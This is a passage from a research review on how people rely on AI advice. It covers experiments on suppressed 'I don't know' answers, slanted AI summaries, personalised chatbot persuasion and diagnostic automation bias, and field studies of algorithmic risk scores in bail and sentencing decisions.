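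Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit to not knowing something when an AI's answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

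In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored responses and found a larger gap, 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

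| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people gave less than half as many right answers with the AI as without it. They must have given up answers they knew, or could have guessed, for wrong ones, because the number of right answers would have stayed about the same if the AI had only led them to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. Those asked about their confidence rated it 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

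Under the payment rule, participants lost nothing by declining a question, and answering made sense only when they were more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, participants with AI and money at stake answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right. At those rates, they would have lost about 36 cents each over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

Still, with the AI available, money raised the share of right answers in all three experiments, and where people could choose whether to ask the AI, money made them ask less often. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, money doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people were probably overriding the AI more. Marcoccia and colleagues infer this from accuracy and didn't record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere. Looking things up seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because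 money made no difference to accuracy among people without AI in the last two experiments.

The researchers had predicted that money would make people more willing to decline, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Where money did make people decline more, the increase was about the same with and without AI. It was only a few points, far smaller than the effect of having the AI at all.

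The fall in "I don't know" answers could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers tried three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect a usable answer. No one has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when an AI is usually right. In that case, the reluctance might do more good than harm.

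The results also differ sharply from older research on advice. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice (a weight of advice of about 0.33). People discount advice more easily when they have their own estimate to defend, and few have a firm opinion about the colour of a cartoon turtle, which may partly explain the difference.

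### Summaries that lean one way

Money and feedback can improve filtering only if somebody knows the right answer. Many questions people ask have no agreed answer, or have agreed facts but no agreed way to weigh them. Someone deciding whether to support adding fluoride to the local water can look up its effects on teeth, but also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should choose.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was also in the results,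 so all participants had the same facts on the page, including those the summary left out.

Participants' attitudes moved towards the summary anyway. On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 and the harm summaries lowered them by 0.40, or about a quarter of a standard deviation each way. If half of the people who saw no summary were favourable and attitudes followed a bell curve, about 60% would be favourable after reading a benefit summary and about 40% after a harm summary.

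Harm summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they would support. Benefit summaries had no significant effect on either, but the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, which Xu and colleagues attribute to anchoring. But position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support, and summaries in the middle still had an influence. Moving a slanted summary down the page would therefore remove only part of its effect.

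Xu and colleagues also found that people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. They take this as evidence that extra attention doesn't explain their findings. It might also mean that people who read the summary spent less time on the rest of the page, including the results that disagreed with the summary.

The participants had less reason to check than someone with a real question. They looked at a page about a topic they hadn't chosen, couldn't click on anything, and answered questions immediately afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether the shift would last a week or persist after a conversation with a friend who disagreed.

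People responded more sceptically in an experiment on shopping. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers made positive and negative versions of real Amazon summaries, so that "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other. They also varied whether the reviews were positive or negative.

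On average, an AI summary moved people's opinion of a product about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale if they saw it before the reviews, but about 0.4 points if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, the reviews moved people roughly twice as far as the summary did. In about half the cases, the summary didn't change the person's opinion.

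So people could correct a slanted first impression after reading something that contradicted it. But the experiment put the reviews in front of them, whereas a shopper has to scroll down to find them. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in a search are less likely to click on the links below it. Siding with the reviews isn't always better, because an honest summary may draw on thousands of customers, and four reviews could easily be unrepresentative.

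Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. This may partly be because the seller's description had already given people a good impression, so their opinion had more room to fall than to rise.

Participants also said which source had helped them most. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had swayed them more, while the opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. They may well be right, but participants were asked about helpfulness, and they may have known that a summary swayed them without thinking it helped. The comparison also wasn't part of the study's original plan.

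### Advice fitted to the person

A chatbot can fit its argument to the user, which a search summary usually can't. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether this changes decisions. It asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose ones that were about equally attractive. Each came with financial data, an argument for buying and an argument against.

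Participants then discussed their ranking with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings as its own judgment, but the researchers had assigned that ranking in advance without regard to merit. The chatbot was strictly suggestion-only, since its instructions forbade it to ask participants to change their ranking and required it to remind them from time to time that the decision was theirs.

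For half of the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to their lives, for example by relating a company's prospects to their age, job or income. Separately, it adapted its tone to the personalities of half of all participants. Neither change affected the recommended ranking or the evidence.

Adapting the tone had no reliable effect on decisions. But with the personal arguments, 71 of 120 participants (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of 120 (35.0%) without them. The odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking roughly doubled (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). The recommended ranking was arbitrary, so these changes don't show whether participants' decisions got better or worse.

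People who heard the personal arguments felt that the chatbot had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as significantly more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A company that relied on those ratings to check whether its chatbot was steering customers would probably have missed the effect.

Participants who started further from the chatbot's ranking moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. They did have more room to move. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

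The experiment had no group that ranked the companies twice without the chatbot, so some of the 35% may have changed their minds anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between personal and general arguments, which participants received at random. But the investment was imaginary and only 240 people took part, so the results are limited evidence of what people would do with their own savings.

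Wider research on personalised persuasion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which personalised political messages from an AI worked no better than general ones. They also cite larger studies in which the model's training and instructions mattered more than personalisation. Marcoccia and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), as evidence that language models are exceptionally persuasive. If so, a slanted chatbot may not need much information about its users to persuade them.

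### What there is to filter when no answer is wrong

Being persuaded isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Few people would object to that. When a question has no right answer, a shift towards the AI's view shows that the AI had influence, but not whether the influence was bad. That depends on other facts, such as whether the AI left out half of the evidence.

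The measures used for puzzles and mammograms, pass-through rates and harm, don't work here either, because both require a list of wrong suggestions. Each sentence in a summary of sweeteners' benefits may be accurate, and each of the six investment rankings was defensible. A person who checked every claim might find nothing to reject and still be swayed by the slant. Some of the slant comes from what the AI left out, so it is more like the tumour that the software left unmarked than the wrong category on the screen.

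A consistent lean in an assistant's recommendations also adds up across people, like an error in a program that many appraisers consult. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two equally good pension plans, and without advice 500 would choose each. They all consult an assistant, and one in five of those who are advised to choose the other plan switches to it.

If the assistant recommends each plan equally often, 50 people switch in each direction and the totals remain 500 and 500. If it always recommends plan A, 100 people switch from B to A and nobody switches back, so A ends up with 600 customers and B with 400. In both cases, people advised against their own choice keep it four times out of five, but the one-sided advice still moves a tenth of the whole market to plan A.

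No single customer could have noticed that the assistant favored one plan. Each saw only one recommendation, for a good plan that a neutral assistant would also have recommended half the time. Detecting a lean takes a sample of the assistant's answers. If someone asked the same question 100 times, a neutral assistant would recommend plan A about 50 times, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60, so even 70 recommendations would be strong evidence of a lean.

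## Experiments that change when and how the suggestion is shown

An organisation that can't make its AI more accurate can still choose when staff see a suggestion and what appears beside it. It could ask staff for their own answer first, add a confidence score or an explanation, or withhold the suggestion. How much these choices matter depends on how strongly a suggestion influences the person who sees it.

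### Counting tumour cells with and without AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how an AI's suggestion shifts experts' estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a real model, very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

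The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version of weight of advice that ignores direction, so the mean of 0.51 doesn't necessarily mean that the experts ended up about halfway between their own first figure and the AI's. Suppose an expert first says 40% and the AI's figure is 60%. She scores 0.5 if she ends up at 50%, but she still scores 0.25 if she ends up at 30%, further from the AI's figure than she started. Few people give exactly the same figure when they judge an image twice, so even experts who ignored the AI would have scored above zero.

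A regression that does take direction into account gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's figure. The 0.44 is probably a little high too. The AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both reflect the real share of tumour cells, so the AI's figure would help to predict the second estimate even if the expert had not seen it. The study had no group that estimated twice without AI, which would have shown how much to subtract.

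If an adviser is about as accurate as you are and errs for unrelated reasons, moving halfway toward their figure will usually give you a better estimate than either figure alone. The experts only partly filtered out the AI's bad figures, though. They moved less when the AI was further from the truth than their own first estimate, but they still moved toward it.

Time pressure raised the mean weight experts gave the AI's suggestion from 0.48 to 0.54, although hurried estimates are also less consistent, which could explain some of the rise. The weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Experts who felt surer of their assisted estimates had relied on the AI more.

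These estimates help decide whether a sample can be used for one kind of DNA test, which needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved across the 25% line to the AI's side. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, 38 of these switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while 29 corrected a wrong answer. Some of the experts might have switched on a second look even without the AI.

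Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 spoiled answers as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was on the correct side of the cutoff, so it would look small even if experts accepted most of the AI's errors.

### Making people think first

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's suggestion can weaken its influence. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, in which the software makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other forms make them wait for the suggestion or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, concluded that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

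Later experiments had more mixed results. Having to ask for the AI's answer doesn't seem to make people think much. In the puzzle and film experiments, most participants had to open the chatbot or request its answer, and those who did usually accepted the answer.

Having people answer before they see the suggestion had mixed effects in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, and it may also keep them from using good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions made physicians significantly more accurate if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. Physicians who already have a diagnosis in mind are presumably less likely to accept a suggested one, whether it is right or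 wrong.

People may not put much effort into an answer they know they can change, as perhaps happened in the kidney trial. If a hospital requires a first answer, staff could treat it as a formality.

### A traffic light for doubtful answers

A confidence score can help people decide which suggestions to doubt, but only if the score is low when the AI is wrong. The X-ray model assigned near-certain confidence to one of its wrong diagnoses. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to synergy.

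Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took the warning from other models instead. In their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors, as in the same group's earlier trial.

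Physicians in the treatment group also saw a nudge with ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of the recommendation for the case at hand. The rating appeared as a number and a traffic light, and the researchers calculated it by averaging over three language models from different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how much the nudge helped when the recommendation was wrong. If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with correct recommendations, the gain in the other three was about 15 points. But a green light could also have raised scores by leading sceptical physicians to accept a correct recommendation, in which case the gain in the other three was smaller. The trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts, because everyone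 in the treatment group saw both.

The traffic light may have worked better in this trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and three other models could probably detect many of them easily. ChatGPT's own mistakes could be harder to catch, since another model may well make the same mistake and turn the light green.

A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red is still deferring to models, but to three instead of one. That could be a very good policy, but it is not evidence that people can find the errors by themselves, and neither were the warnings in the bird experiment.

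### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues compared ways of explaining a suggestion. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

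| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the diagnosis was right and whether the explanation was right. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first item as the answer. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning is clearly different from zero (interval 5.3 to 19.2).

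Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone followed it about as rarely when it was wrong. That comparison rests on few errors, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step version and five in the diagnosis-only version.

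Step-by-step reasoning may have had an advantage over the bare diagnosis partly because the advice was better. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, and the radiologists were also a little more willing to follow its correct advice in that format. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, but they point out that this also discards the cases in which the AI made the most difference.

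The list did much worse on errors, which is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors considering other diagnoses. GPT-4's first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they so often chose the first of the five. Perhaps they took the first item as GPT-4's answer, like the hypothetical junior doctor who settled on condition A.

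Radiologists without AI might have made some of the same wrong diagnoses, so these figures measure how often diagnoses matched wrong advice, not how much harm the advice caused. Comparing only accuracy can still miss differences in how often people follow wrong advice. The list and the bare diagnosis were only 2.5 points apart in overall accuracy, but radiologists followed wrong advice more than twice as often with the list. Haag's meta-analysis of explanations would not have detected such a difference. Asking the radiologists wouldn't have revealed it either, because they rated the three formats about equally helpful.

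### Keeping the person and the AI apart

All these designs show the AI's answer to the person who makes the decision. Berger and colleagues tested a rule that doesn't, which they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when their vote could change the result.

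Berger and colleagues simulated this rule, since nobody in the ten datasets had worked under it. They took the answers people had given without AI, applied the rule to every pair of people who had judged the same case, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 points (beer reviews) to 6.6 points (fake hotel reviews), though the interval includes zero in four of them.

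They also compared the rule with advice that came with explanations, in 16 experimental conditions from four of the datasets. The rule did better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three. The 11 are weaker evidence than they look, because in three of them people saw an explanation, such as highlighted words, but not the AI's answer, and in seven others the interval for the difference includes zero. In the remaining one, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and the rule was ahead by about three points. The three conditions in which the rule did worse all used hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

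The rule's overall gain came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice, but where the AI was wrong it was 11.9 points less accurate. Advice had raised people's accuracy by only about five points where the AI was right and lowered it by about five where the AI was wrong. On the AI's errors, the rule was 17 points less accurate than people working alone. So although the rule did the most to keep human judgment independent, it let through more of the AI's errors than showing people the suggestion did.

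This is because the AI's answer wins the vote if at least one of the two people agrees with it, so both have to be right to outvote it when it is wrong. If each person is right on 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and their errors on those cases are unrelated, both are right on only 36% of them.

In every 100 decisions in the pooled data, the first person disagreed with the AI about 21 times when it was right and about 13 times when it was wrong. The table uses averages reported by Berger and colleagues to estimate how many of these disagreements would end in a right decision. The last two rows are fixed policies added for comparison.

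| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21) | AI wrong (13) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Always the first person | 0 | 13 | 13 |

By this rough arithmetic, the rule did about as well overall as accepting the AI's answer every time, though it did better in some datasets and worse in others. It also catches six of those 13 errors, while always accepting the AI's answer catches none. The rule has an advantage over advice because people mostly don't take correct advice when they disagree with it.

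### Telling good advice from bad

Berger and colleagues asked whether advised people fell short because they followed the AI too rarely or because they followed it in the wrong cases. They used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can detect a signal from how readily they report one. Here, the "signal" is that the AI's advice is correct.

The model starts with disagreements. Let *h* be the share of right advice that people adopt when it contradicts their own answer, and *f* the share of wrong advice. Both rates then become distances on a bell curve through a function *z*, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The model has two measures:

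discrimination: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

response bias: c = −½ · [z(h) + z(f)]

A person with d′ = 0 adopts right and wrong advice equally often, so she can't tell them apart. A positive *c* means she tends to reject advice whatever its quality, and a negative *c* means she tends to accept it.

In the pooled data, people adopted 34% of correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of wrong advice. From these averages, d′ is about 0.43 and *c* is about 0.63. People were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and they were generally reluctant to follow either.

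The two weaknesses call for different remedies, and only better judgement of the advice would both raise accuracy and reduce the number of AI errors people accept. If training made people neutral towards advice (c = 0) but no better at judging it, they would adopt about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. Of the 34 disagreements, they would get about 20 right instead of 17.5, but they would also accept 5.4 of the AI's errors instead of 2.6. If they stayed as reluctant as before but became better judges (d′ = 1), they would get just under 21 right and accept only 1.7 errors.

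The full model also needs the accuracy of each party. If *p* is the person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, then:

accuracy with advice = p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·a·h

accuracy with the rule = p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The terms cover the cases that both get right, those that only the person gets right, and those that only the AI gets right. The formulas differ only in who settles a disagreement. An advised person settles it correctly at rate 1 − f when only the person was right and at rate h when only the AI was right. A second person acting as tie-breaker does so at rate *p* in both cases, which reflects only their skill at the task. This second formula assumes that people and AI err on unrelated cases, but the data contradict that. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and only 47% when it was wrong.

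The model correctly predicted whether advice or the rule would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. It also shows how the problem varies between tasks. On hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, people could have matched the rule just by following the AI more. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Those participants were already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have closed the gap. Explanations did not clearly improve discrimination or willingness to follow advice overall.

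The second formula also shows when the rule can be more accurate than the AI alone. The rule overturns a correct AI answer when both people are wrong, and fixes an AI error when both people are right. It therefore improves on the AI only if (1 − a)·p² is larger than a·(1 − p)². With a 90% accurate AI, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time, and with a 98% accurate AI, more than 87.5%. The radiologist in the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time, and an equally good colleague could improve on the first AI's accuracy but would reduce the second's.

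### Independence or stubbornness

People kept their first answer 80% of the time when it was right and the AI's was wrong, and 66% of the time when it was wrong and the AI's was right. Someone who kept two-thirds of their answers without looking at the advice would score about the same in both cases, so the 80% alone doesn't show the independence that the filtering claim needs. Only the 14-point difference is evidence that people recognised which answer was better.

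Having committed to an answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this, and the data can't show that asking for an answer first makes people stubborn. Berger and colleagues report the same tendencies in all ten datasets, including four in which advised people never gave a first answer. For those four, they inferred how many people had changed their minds by comparing them with a separate group that had no AI. In three of the other datasets, people gave an answer and then saw the advice, and in the remaining three, they had judged the same cases in an earlier phase or session.

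The inferred figures may exaggerate people's reluctance to accept advice. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the paper's method records that nobody accepted the advice, even though nobody needed persuading. The 80% may also overstate people's independence because, in the news headline and colonoscopy datasets, Berger and colleagues counted an AI answer of "unsure" or "undefined" as wrong advice. It is easier for people to keep their own view when the AI doesn't offer one.

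The rearrest experiment could test commitment better because it randomly assigned people to predict before or after seeing the AI's score. Berger and colleagues used only the participants who predicted first. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis used both groups and found slightly worse discrimination among those who predicted first. This is some evidence that committing to an answer makes people hold on to it without helping them choose better.

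Resisting the AI's suggestions can still be worthwhile when some mistakes are worse than others. If the advised people in the table had accepted the AI's answer in every disagreement, they would have gained about 14 right answers and let through about 10 wrong ones. Their resistance was therefore worse than always accepting if all mistakes are equally harmful, but better if letting an AI error through does at least a third more damage than rejecting a right suggestion. A hospital worried about rare, disastrous errors might want its staff to be harder to persuade than average accuracy alone would justify, although indiscriminate resistance also means rejecting many right suggestions.

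### The cost of second opinions

Hiding the AI's answer takes almost no extra work, but a second person has to break the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. In their main results, Berger and colleagues report that the rule needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and up to 49% for hotel reviews. Their table of costs gives a slightly lower minimum of 20%, for experienced endoscopists. On average, people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so 1,000 cases would require about 330 extra judgments and produce roughly 45 more correct decisions, or one for every seven extra judgments.

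The comparison with advice is slightly uneven because the rule uses two people on the difficult cases and advice uses only one. Some of the 4.45 points may therefore come from the extra person rather than from hiding the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues didn't test a fairer alternative, in which an advised person could call in a colleague whenever she disagreed with the AI.

How the rule compares with advice also depends on who breaks the tie. In the five studies where the same people judged the same cases with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted the people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the rule beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how accurate the first person was, but with one from the bottom third it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. They suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would then see only the contested cases.

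That is sensible, but the gains are probably smaller than these figures, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to pick the top third and to simulate their tie-breaking. In the deepfake study each person judged about ten videos, so some of the top third had been lucky, and the simulation treated their lucky answers as evidence of skill.

If an office calls in a real tie-breaker only when a colleague and the AI disagree, she knows before she opens the file that the case is contested, which the simulated tie-breakers didn't know. If she also knows that the AI is usually right in such disputes, she has a reason to guess which answer it gave and side with it. The office could hide the disagreement by mixing in cases on which the colleague and the AI agreed, but it would have to pay for those judgments too.

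## Field studies of judges and caseworkers who receive algorithmic scores

Unlike participants in experiments, judges and caseworkers who receive risk scores decide about real defendants and children. They often use the same tool for years and may have to defend a bad decision in public. These conditions could make them rely on the score more or less. High stakes give them a reason to check it, and long use gives them time to learn what it misses. But a judge who releases a defendant despite a high score will look careless if the defendant then commits a crime, which is a reason to follow the score.

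Field researchers also lack something that planted-error experiments provide, which is knowledge of the right answer.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have missed it if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see. If they counted only mistakes among released defendants, a judge who jailed nearly everybody would seem to make very few.

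*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get around much of this problem by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it. Without it, she releases 750 defendants, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With it, she releases 740, of whom 610 return and 130 don't.

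Wrong releases fell by 20. Nobody knows how many defendants she jailed needlessly in either group, but random assignment means that about the same number in each would have returned if released. With the score she released ten more of those people, so she must have jailed ten fewer of them. Her errors therefore fell by 30, although the number she made in each group remains unknown. The method requires that seeing the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, she told defendants their scores and this changed their behavior.

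Estimating how the score would have done without the judge is harder. Where the two agree, there is no difference to measure. Where the judge released someone the score would have jailed, researchers can see how that person behaved. The only unknown is how the people she jailed would have behaved if the score had released them. Researchers can calculate the result first assuming that all of them would have returned to court, then assuming that none would, and the true result lies between the two.

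Researchers who can't randomise the score sometimes rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less by chance. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict colleague would have jailed, and how those defendants behave gives an idea of what the strict judge's prisoners would have done if released. In other fields, an outside source may record outcomes for everybody, as hospitals do when children are injured.

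### One judge's bail decisions in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first field experiment on giving a judge risk scores. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

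Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed 1,891 cases from this trial. A computer can calculate the recommendation even when the judge doesn't see it, so they could count how often the judge's decision differed from it in those cases. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts they report.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail demanded, when recommended | 43% | 52% |
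| Cash bail demanded, when not recommended | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail demanded, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

The judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was visible, compared with 30% of the cases where it was not, so the first figure alone does not show how much the recommendation influenced the judge. Showing it shifted about six decisions in every hundred towards it and left the overall rate of cash bail almost unchanged.

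Those shifts didn't detectably improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from somebody who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to somebody who then misbehaved. Showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions, whether misbehaviour meant missing court, a new crime or a new violent crime. In cases where the recommendation was cash bail, they found no sign that seeing it made the judge better at overriding it correctly.

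The judge's disagreements with the recommendation seem to have spared many defendants unnecessary cash bail, which would have been substantially more common if the judge had always followed it. How much that matters depends on how one weighs unnecessary cash bail against wrong releases. If the concern is new violent crime, the judge deciding alone did better than the recommendation even if unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, the judge's advantage is clear only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad.

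This result may be due more to the formula than to the scores. The formula recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, but only 18% missed court, 25% were accused of a new crime and 5% of a new violent crime. A formula that strict will recommend cash bail for many people who would have behaved well, even if the scores rank defendants sensibly. A more lenient cutoff might have done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions.

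Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for a rule that would show the judge the recommendation only where it helped. The best rule they found showed it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, and reduced wrong decisions by about one percentage point. These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. One judge decided the cases in both groups, so a different judge might have used the recommendation better or worse.

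### Judges who depart for their own reasons

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A 2019 version of the paper reported that high-scoring defendants got longer sentences and low-scoring defendants got shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, a change that a one-hour experiment could not have shown.

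The judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac read as a sign that the judges had other aims. For example, a judge may think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old and give him a shorter sentence, even though young people reoffend more. That departure is an error if the only aim is to reduce crime, but it could reflect a reasonable view about punishment, and a more accurate score would give the judge no reason to change that view.

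This makes it hard to say whether the judges' departures improved outcomes in Virginia, but they don't seem to have served the state's aim. According to the abstract of Stevenson's talk at Harvard, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to lower prison populations, but the net number of people in prison didn't fall.

### Overriding a bail algorithm at random

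Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied individual judges' bail decisions in an American city from October 2016 onwards. They used methods designed for outcomes that are visible only when a judge releases the defendant. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

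A judge who often overrides an algorithm can look very independent even if the overrides are no better than random. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court. A judge who jails 25 of the 100 at random would jail five of those 20 on average, while one who notices relevant information the algorithm lacks might also jail 25 people but include 15 of the 20.

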